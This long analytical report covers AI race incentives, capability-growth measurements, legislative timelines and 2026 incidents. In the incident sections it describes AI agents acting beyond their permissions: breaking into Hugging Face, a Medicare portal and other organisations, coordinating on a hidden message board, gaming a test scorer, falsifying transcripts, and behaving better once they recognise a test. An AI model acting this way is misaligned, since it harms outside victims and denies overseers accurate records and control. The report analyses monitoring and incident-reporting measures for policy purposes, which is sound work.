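Coordinating a pause gets harder with several rivals. If a company has five rivals and each independently has a 90% chance of pausing, the chance that all five pause is only 59%. One company that doesn't believe in the danger can keep the others racing.

### When better beliefs don't help

The reply works only for some values of *d*. If everyone correctly believes that *d* is 0.5, both companies will still race unless an enforceable agreement stops them. Better evidence can make things worse if it shows that the danger is smaller than the companies feared.

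Companies may also agree that the race is dangerous but think their own part in it isn't. Suppose the two companies impose different risk costs. The first suffers the risk cost of the second's racing whatever it does, so only its own risk cost should affect its choice. A company that puts its own at 0.5 and its rival's at 5 will therefore race, even though it's very afraid of the race. This resembles Anthropic's reason for existing. Amodei thinks a careful company can make the whole industry safer by taking part, for instance because rivals competing with it for staff copy its good practices. He may be right, but every developer can tell itself it's the careful one. His September essay tries to counter this by asking every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

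Learning about AI can also make winning look more valuable. In the game, a lone racer gets 4 − *d*. If a company or government comes to think that winning is worth 10 instead of 4, it will race against a paused rival unless *d* is above 7. Evidence that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous also suggests that whoever controls it will be very rich or very strong. A president who hears that AI could decide which country dominates the century may conclude that he has to build it faster. Proponents of better epistemics therefore can't assume that more understanding leads to more caution, because it would have to raise the estimated danger by more than the estimated prize.

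The reply fails most clearly when the risk falls on other people. A disaster that killed everyone would kill the developers too, but many lesser disasters would mostly harm people who have no say in the race. Suppose racing does 20 units of expected harm to the public and only 0.5 to each company. A selfish company that knows both numbers exactly will still race, so better information would not stop it.

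Somebody else then has to change the payoffs. If the government fines each company that races an amount *f*, the fine has the same effect on a company's choice as adding *f* to the risk cost. In this example, a fine above 1.5 would make pausing the best choice whatever the rival did. Knowledge matters again here, because legislators, officials and voters, rather than the companies, need to understand the danger well enough to impose the fine and notice when a company deserves it.

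Amodei now asks for something like this himself. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) reports his argument that self-regulation isn't enough, because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. He wants regulators to be able to block the training or use of a model whose abilities have grown without matching improvements in safety. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would go further and ban superintelligent AI.

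The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei says a lot about how to control AI but nothing about how to control the officials who would have power over it. He also fears that large companies would write the rules to keep out small ones, although Amodei wants the law to cover only frontier developers. Bad regulation could indeed worsen companies' incentives, for example by punishing a careful company and missing a reckless one.

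No government can make the United States or China pause by fining them, so the two would have to agree to it. Given the payoffs above, each would need to believe that *d* is greater than 1 and that the other believes it too, or they would need a way to enforce the agreement. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. It might help each side learn what the other fears, but it doesn't commit either of them to slowing down.

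## How much time fast AI progress leaves for a response

Unless there is an agreement to slow down, the time left to respond depends largely on how fast AI improves. A common measure of this is the time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. Comparing the growth of the time horizon with the time governments take to pass laws gives a rough idea of how much AI improves while a society is still responding.

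### How fast the time horizon grows

METR times skilled professionals on a large set of software tasks. It then has an AI model attempt each task six times and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people took. The model's time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model works alone. Models usually finish several times faster than people.

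Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the measure and found that the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, which had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and estimated a doubling time of 89 days from the data since 2024. Later estimates from the UK's AI Security Institute, which used an 80% success rate, and from Anthropic are around four months.

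The 89-day figure rests on only about two years of data, and in March METR corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements. Newer models have also been harder to measure. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. GPT-5.6 Sol's measured horizon ranged from 11 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat.

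In November METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse when a task requires judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

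Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a Capabilities Index. The best score on it has risen by a fairly steady 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. This is compatible with METR's trend, since the best models' horizon can double at regular intervals while their index score rises by the same amount each time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering and first came out in late 2024. So progress probably sped up around then, but it's less clear from public models whether it has sped up again.

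OpenAI's safety classifications also rose quickly. In February 2026 it treated a model as "High" risk in cybersecurity for the first time, and in September it gave GPT-6 Astra its first "Critical" rating, the highest level. The seven months between them are only a rough measure of the pace of progress, because the first rating was a precaution and OpenAI sets the levels and decides when a model has reached them.

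### How long a law takes

Three laws on frontier AI show how long it can take to get from a proposal to a duty that a government can enforce.

| Law | First proposed | Enforceable from | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 64 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |

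The European figure is a little unfair. The European Commission wrote its proposal before ChatGPT existed, and legislators later added most of the rules for general-purpose models. Those rules also took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. But even if we count from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the wait for enforcement was about 44 months.

California's figure understates how long the state took, because its legislators had already spent much of 2024 on SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. Counting from the introduction of that bill, California took 23 months. SB 53 also requires less than SB 1047 would have. It mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. More demanding duties can take longer, and Illinois's SB 315 doesn't require audits until 2028. These examples are also all successes, and a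 list that included failed bills would look much worse.

AI changed a great deal while legislators worked. Lee puts the time horizon of the model behind the original ChatGPT at about 30 seconds. By May 2026 METR had measured Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, so the horizon had grown at least 1,900-fold before Europe could enforce its rules. When the RAISE Act was a new bill, the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes. That horizon had grown at least 19-fold by May 2026, almost eight months before the law took effect.

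### What happens during a 24-month process

If the time horizon doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(24/*T*) during a 24-month legislative process. The table shows the result for a model that starts with a 16-hour horizon, with a working year taken as 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Growth in 24 months | Horizon at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 11-fold | about a month of work |
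| 4 months | 64-fold | about half a year of work |
| 89 days | about 300-fold | more than two years of work |

This growth is in the length of tasks, and it doesn't make AI 300 times as dangerous. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. METR compares its human times to those of a new employee who knows nothing about the project. It also found that models do much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test does. A criminal or a rogue AI system would face messier work, against defenders who respond. Danger also depends on what the task is, who has access to the model, and which safeguards are in place. A model that can write a year's worth of accounting software may be harmless, while a much weaker one could do great damage if it knows how to make a pathogen.

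A danger may also appear only once models reach a certain level of ability. Suppose a certain kind of cyberattack becomes possible when models can do tasks ten times as long as they can now, which takes 3.3 doublings. If task length doubles every seven months, the attack becomes possible after about 23 months, so a law that takes 24 months to pass would be about a month late. With a doubling time of four months, the attack becomes possible after about 13 months, and with a doubling time of 89 days, after about 10 months. A legislature that could act in 12 months would be in time at the two slower rates but late at the fastest.

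Better knowledge could do little in the last case, because SB 53 spent most of its 12 months in the deciding and carrying-out stages. It would help only if it led the legislature to start earlier or skip some of the usual steps.

### How AI could shorten the window further

These calculations assume a constant doubling time, but AI could shorten it by speeding up AI research. Rodriguez describes how this recursive self-improvement (RSI) would work in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* If a company hands a large part of its coding and experiments to an AI model, the next, more powerful model arrives sooner. That model does even more of the work, so its successor arrives sooner still. The company also has less time to check that each model is safe before using it to build the next one.

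Suppose the first generation of models takes six months to develop, and each generation makes research 25% faster, so that the next takes 20% less time. Developers would then produce seven generations in 24 months, instead of the four they would produce without this feedback. By 30 months the number of generations would be infinite, which is impossible. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, explain that in natural systems frictions usually slow such growth long before it becomes infinite. They add that nobody knows when AI research would slow in this way.

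Improvements will probably get harder to find. If each generation makes research 25% faster but the next improvement also takes 25% more work, every generation will still take six months. The loop accelerates progress only if the extra speed outweighs the extra difficulty. AI could therefore do most of the research at a company without the pace rising, so measures of how much work AI does can be misleading about how fast progress is.

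Anthropic has published several measures of that kind. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings. A typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. In October, employees using its best internal model estimated that they worked about 12 times as fast as they would without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast.

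### Whether the pace has doubled

Anthropic has set itself a line at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August it said it didn't believe it had reached that line. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. Since October 2025, it found, the test scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

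METR's wider estimate, which allows for doubts about the scores, is 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused it.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed its line. That is a reasonable reading but not the only one. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra pace, it raises the pace by itself to about 1.7 times (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which is just short of two. The uncertainty is also large enough to put the true figure on either side.

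Outsiders can't do much to reduce this uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his explanation that revealing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. He may be right, but legislators then have to set their timetable without being able to check how fast AI development is moving.

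METR also notes that the scores come from tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves fastest, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's scores might reflect a jump more than a lasting change of pace. dprkay (2026) replotted the scores in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and found that they fit fairly well with one large jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at about 1.6 times the earlier pace. A single jump shortens the response window by a fixed number of months, a doubled pace halves it, and only a loop that keeps accelerating would go on shortening it.

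The acceleration is also hard to see from released models. thezvi notes that someone looking only at those models could explain the scores by the jump alone, and that the case for a faster pace depends on three models Anthropic hasn't released. This might be why Epoch's index still looks steady. A government watching public models may therefore think it has more time than it does.

There is better evidence that AI isn't yet doing AI research by itself. METR asked models to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human volunteers had already made 82 improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each further 1% speedup had cost roughly $2,500 of human work. With up to $10,000 per attempt, the two best AI models gained only about 1% and 1.5%. Newer models may do better, but a system that adds so little won't start an intelligence explosion without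 people.

AI that can't yet automate all research can still speed researchers up. METR found that Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. In an earlier review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could accelerate research a lot before automating all of it.

OpenAI's figures from real work are similarly mixed. Its *Research acceleration* estimates that from March to October, its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models efficiently. OpenAI says people remain central to its research.

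In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data like these to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He is right about the level of ability, since OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time at tasks of two to four hours, while METR's tests had already put the best models at 16 hours or more. He also thinks real-world progress is much slower at a success rate of 80%.

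But OpenAI's agents have improved quickly at lower success rates. In October they did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could do at a given low success rate had more than doubled in seven months. If that pace continued through a 24-month legislative process, that length would grow more than 11-fold, though from a lower starting point than METR's.

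These findings are good evidence that AI speeds up research but only weak evidence that the loop sustains itself. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because it had changed its mind several times during the investigation. A legislature can plan on the four-month trend, but it has reason to worry that it will have less time to respond than the trend suggests.

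### Which dangers leave time for a law

AI's growing ability to attack computer systems leaves little time for a response. OpenAI gave its first Critical rating for this risk seven months after its first High rating. If legislators had started only at the High rating, even a law that moved as fast as SB 53 would have arrived five months after the Critical one. Companies can restrict access to a dangerous model, but the same ability soon gets cheaper.

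Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, an attack that needs $1 million of computing today would cost at most $62,500 in two years. Legislators who are too late to affect the first dangerous model can therefore still act before most criminals can afford to run one like it. They lose much of that time if someone steals the first model or a company publishes a similar one for anyone to download.

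New biological weapons might come more slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up research less where it depends on slow or expensive experiments, as drug development does. But that delay gives no extra time to prepare for weapons that specialists already know how to make, because an AI model may only need to explain existing methods to a novice.

Loss of control could leave the least time to respond, since it may happen inside a company before the public has heard of the model. The three unreleased models behind Anthropic's faster pace finished training between July and October 2026. A law that applies only when a company releases a model would not affect such systems, however quickly it passed, so legislators would have to cover internal use too.

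Concentration of power probably leaves more time to respond, at least where it requires armies and government offices to adopt AI, which they tend to do slowly. But a ruler who benefits from the delay can also use that time, and may control the legislature that would have to act.

### Faster ways to act

Governments can sometimes respond without passing a new law. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, ten days after ChatGPT had leaked information about some of its users. The authority could act quickly because European privacy law already gave it the power. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy and restored it about a month later, after making changes. More recently, The Decoder reported that the US government was blocking Anthropic's Mythos 5 shortly after its release.

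An authority with emergency powers can usually act only on the kind of harm its law covers, and blocking a product doesn't stop a company from using the model internally. Governments can also misuse these powers or use them in response to a false alarm.

Companies can act about as quickly. OpenAI paused some of its training within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic later delayed a training run by six weeks. But these pauses are short compared with a legislative process. At a four-month doubling time, the time horizon grows by about 27% in six weeks, and covering 24 months would take about 17 consecutive six-week pauses. Unless rivals also pause, frontier AI keeps advancing.

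A legislature can get much of the speed of an emergency order by writing an if-then commitment into law before the danger is clear and letting a regulator decide when the commitment applies. Amodei's proposed waiting period, which an agency could extend, would work similarly. The remaining delay would then depend much more on how soon someone noticed a warning sign and told the regulator.

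## How quickly warning signs are noticed and reported

In 2026, AI systems at several companies broke into other organisations' computers during training or testing. These incidents were warning signs that companies could lose control of their AI. Their dates show how long the first stages of a response currently take. A dash in the table means no date is clearly established.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the victim or authorities knew | When the public knew |
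|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July; OpenAI's role on 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| OpenAI's agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | — | 30 July |
| A Google model's breach | May | — | — | About 19 September |

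### Signs that staff saw but didn't understand

Hugging Face noticed the attack quickly. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, the company told users that it had detected an intrusion earlier that week, two to five days after the attack began. One AI system helped by sorting security alerts, and another analysed a log of more than 17,000 events in hours rather than the usual days. Commercial AI models had refused to analyse the log because their safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker, so the company used a model it could run on its own computers. At the time of the disclosure, the company still didn't know whose AI had attacked it.

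OpenAI didn't know either. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI's network. The next day its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

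Attribution therefore took nine days from the start of the attack, and it could easily have taken longer. OpenAI started the investigation because its agents had also attacked the company's own systems, and the alert on 19 July had nothing to do with Hugging Face.

Nine days is also short only if we count from the attack. OpenAI's staff had seen usable warning signs for weeks:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board that agents had set up to communicate with each other. It also saw agents getting onto the internet when they weren't allowed to.
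- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test who were using the message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after the agents had crashed an internal service, responders discovered that they had also taken control of it. OpenAI shut the service down, fixed some weaknesses and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

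The first of these signs appeared 46 days before the attack started and 55 days before OpenAI's discovery on 20 July. Interpreting the signs was the slow stage. OpenAI admits that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't grasp the significance of the message board, and that some of the early signs could have led to an earlier response.

It's easy to judge the staff too harshly in hindsight. A company that runs huge numbers of agents presumably sees many strange alerts, and most may lead to nothing. Without those numbers, we can't tell whether the staff were careless or the sign was as ambiguous as Yudkowsky expects such signs to be.

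OpenAI also continued to interpret the incident after disclosing it. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said publicly that the models had been trying to get the solutions to their test. It first described the message board on 5 August, at a security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a fuller explanation on 26 August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

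In July the incident looked like a model going to extremes to cheat on a test, but by late August it looked like hundreds of agents cooperating against the people testing them. A government that had acted on the July account might have chosen the wrong response.

The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, between 29 July and 16 August. They had over a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they left much of this to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that narrower ones could give the public basic facts sooner. OpenAI's handling of its own investigation was outside the scope of the three investigators' work, so the public mostly has to rely on OpenAI to explain why the signs in May and June led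 to so little.

### Eighty-three days to an email

In June, an experimental OpenAI model was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. It found a way into non-public parts of the service that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the model retrieved internal files and credentials but no patient records.

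OpenAI discovered this only because it started reviewing old training and test runs after the attack on Hugging Face. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tips from the public.

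That makes 83 days. Counting from 18 June to 10 September gives 84, but this combines the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the email.

The government then moved faster. Staff at Services Australia saw the email after about 36 hours. On 15 September they confirmed the weakness and informed the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency that also handles cybersecurity. They took the portal offline about half an hour later. The prime minister's office heard about the incident on 19 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 23 September. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* quotes his complaint that OpenAI had taken "way too long".

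Detection took longest, but OpenAI's 29 days of silence are harder to excuse. OpenAI had to search billions of runs and may have wanted to be sure of its facts before contacting anyone. But it could have sent a short warning in August and kept investigating. The agency confirmed the problem and took the portal offline within five days of the email, and could presumably have done so a month earlier if warned.

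Officials also disagreed about how much the incident mattered. Services Australia rated the impact "low" and told its minister that the incident had no regulatory implications, while Prime Minister Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive that Australia was extremely concerned. Both reactions make sense, because the agency was judging the damage to a statistics portal, while Albanese was reacting to an AI system that had broken into a government service without anyone telling it to.

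An organisation that ranks incidents by damage will tend to rank early warning signs low, because they often do little damage. It may then not show them to the people best able to interpret them. Australia has an AI Safety Institute, but Services Australia hadn't contacted it by 19 September, when someone in the minister's office asked whether it had. The agency's security chief replied that his team had concentrated on verifying the breach and limiting the damage.

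### One breach leads companies to others

*Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, an article by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, describes how an Anthropic model, across three incidents, reached the internet from a partner's test environment and broke into three organisations. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April, so the public learned of the earliest at least 13 weeks afterwards. In Google's case, the breach happened in May and the company confirmed it around 19 September, 16 to 20 weeks later.

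We can't tell from these dates which stage was slowest. If Anthropic found its breaches in late July, almost the whole delay was in detection, but if it found them in May and kept quiet, most of the delay was in disclosure. Better monitoring could shorten a delay in detection, while a legal deadline could shorten a delay in disclosure. Incident reports should therefore give the dates on which the event happened, the developer discovered it and the developer told the victim.

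The timing suggests that detection was the main problem at Anthropic, which made its announcement nine days after OpenAI's. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Meta also said in the weeks after the attack that its models had hacked real systems during testing. Several companies are unlikely to have independently made the same discovery in the same few weeks, so the attack on Hugging Face probably prompted them to look.

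### What happened next

The companies responded to the attack within days. OpenAI stopped the test its agents had been taking and by 25 July had shut down all use of the main model involved. Longer pauses in training followed within weeks.

OpenAI also now has an AI monitor read the agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a flag. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI says this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

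This is weak evidence about the next incident, because OpenAI tested the monitor on an attack the company already understood. The rule about pausing is the more important change. In June the on-call staff got an alert but let the test continue because they didn't understand it. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause the test unless they could show that the alert was harmless, so OpenAI could have responded without first interpreting it correctly.

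American authorities took about a month to respond to OpenAI's disclosure. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to the company in August to ask for more details. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company for information on 24 August, 34 days after the disclosure.

In Australia, Albanese announced a taskforce on the day he made the breach public. OpenAI apologised five days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and described new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

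Information Age reports that the incident has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law, which it plans to introduce in 2027. The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. Even if the government introduced a bill on 1 January, another 100 days would have passed, and Parliament would still have to pass it. So detection and disclosure were too slow in this case, but the government will probably take longer to decide on a law.

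### What deliberate tests miss

Developers also test their models for dangerous abilities, to find them before an accident does. These tests partly worked before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI pointed out in July that the UK's AI Security Institute had already found GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, increasingly able to carry out long and complex cyber operations. It said the incident implied that such abilities also work in the real world. The tests had measured what a model could do, but they hadn't predicted that hundreds of agents would together attack a real company without being told to.

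A model's behaviour also depends heavily on how people set it up. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when it runs with ChatGPT's usual tools and instructions. This is good news for ChatGPT's users, but a company could find a model well behaved in its public form and still learn little about how it acts in the company's own research.

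Some tests are now too easy to measure the most capable models. METR considers its time horizons unreliable above 16 hours, because it has so few tasks that long. A model with a horizon of 20 hours and one with a horizon of 200 might both succeed at nearly every task, so METR could miss a tenfold improvement. Harder tests take a lot of work to make. If METR wanted 100 tasks that each take a skilled person 160 hours, timing one person on each would take 16,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work.

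When tests are too easy or too unlike real use, companies often report only that they can't rule out a danger. On 7 August, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It gave the model that rating on 1 September, 25 days later. The phrase means only that the tests failed to show the model was below that level. A very cautious company with a fairly weak model could use the same words as a company whose model is almost certainly dangerous, so legislators can't learn much from the phrase.

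Models that recognise a test cause a further problem, because they may behave better than they otherwise would. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous, and a test raises the alarm for 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. A model that passes then has about a 1.2% chance of being dangerous:

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.012

Now suppose that half of the dangerous models that would have failed recognise the test and behave well. The test catches only 45% of dangerous models, and the chance that a model is dangerous despite passing rises to about 6.4%:

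(0.1 × 0.55) / (0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.064

The test looks the same to the developer, but a pass leaves over five times as much risk.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised their test and also looked for ways to alter their transcripts, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check them for signs of cheating. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. Developers and outside investigators rely on such transcripts to find out what went wrong, so more extensive falsification could hide a warning sign from both.

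### Whether reporting deadlines would have helped

Several laws set deadlines for reporting AI incidents, among them California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which hasn't taken effect yet. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice specifies how many days that means.

| Rules | Deadline for the first report | When the clock starts |
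|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The developer learns that its model was involved |

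OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face one day after discovering it, faster than any of these rules would require. Its 29-day delay in the Medicare case is longer than any of them allow, and longer than the standard OpenAI later set for itself. Information Age reports that the company said in September it would publicly disclose incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation.

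But the laws may not cover the Medicare breach. California's SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", and most of its definition involves death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Such deception doesn't count if the developer was running a test designed to provoke it. The Medicare breach probably wouldn't qualify, but the attack on Hugging Face might, because the agents tampered with their transcripts and the test was meant to measure hacking rather than deception. The final version of the RAISE Act largely follows California's definition.

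The EU's definition of a serious incident also centres on serious harm, such as a death or a major disruption of critical infrastructure. Copying internal files from a statistics portal may not qualify, and it's unclear how far the reporting duty covers models that a company never releases. All three sets of rules could therefore miss incidents that do little harm but are warning signs of much worse ones.

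The reporting period also starts only when the developer knows about the incident. No deadline in the table would have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to discover the Medicare breach, and a company that never searches its records may never have anything to report. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify critical incidents, but it doesn't set a deadline for finding them.

A rule that covered earlier signs would have helped more, at least in theory. If OpenAI had been required to report the 27 June alert, its report would have been due on 30 June under New York's deadline and on 2 July under the EU's five-day deadline. California's deadline would have fallen on 12 July, the second day of the attack.

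A regulator that received a report on 30 June would have had 11 days to intervene. But it would also have had similar reports from every other developer, and OpenAI's own responders had investigated this alert and let the test continue. Reports of near misses are useful only if the regulator has staff who can interpret them better than the company did.

Who gets the report also matters. Under SB 53, developers report to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the law doesn't require them to tell the victim. OpenAI could have reported the Medicare breach to California the day it discovered the problem without telling Services Australia, leaving the agency's portal vulnerable.

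### The incidents nobody has found

The first table includes only incidents that somebody eventually discovered, so typical delays are probably longer than it shows. Suppose ten breaches happened on the same day four months ago. Companies found four of them, after 5, 30, 80 and 110 days, and nobody has found the other six. The known delays average about 56 days, but the median for all ten must be longer than about 120 days, because six breaches have already gone unnoticed for that long.

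The Medicare breach could easily have gone undiscovered. Nothing in the published timeline suggests that Services Australia had noticed it before OpenAI's email, and OpenAI found it only in a review after a different incident. If the agents had left Hugging Face alone, both breaches would probably be missing from the table.

More cases keep appearing. OpenAI's statement in late September listed four Australian public bodies, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) mentions that OpenAI has since notified Australia of a sixth government site. Anthropic said at the October hearing that a review of its own transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. That is reassuring only if the review was thorough, which outsiders can't easily check.

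For the same reason, the table is a poor guide to which company is safest. A developer that searches carefully finds more incidents and looks worse than one that hardly searches. If the public punishes it for what it discloses, other developers have a reason to search less. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but admit that they edited their account with the worry in mind that it might discourage companies from inviting investigators after a serious incident.

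The incidents also all involved a company's own AI breaking into another organisation's systems, so the company had records to search and the victim had a chance to notice. The developer has no such records when a criminal runs a downloaded model on his own computers. If a company's leaders used AI to seize power, they might control the records themselves.

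## How good forecasts of AI progress have been

Even if a society is slow to find incidents, a forecast can give it time to respond before anything has gone wrong. A forecast is useful only if it comes early enough and is about something that affects a decision.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports one of the few large sets of AI forecasts old enough to check. Over four months in 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions about AI and other threats to humanity. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about geopolitics. The tournament's organisers rewarded participants for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Participants made the last changes to their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

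Three of the AI questions were about scores on tests for language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). Another was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

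| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

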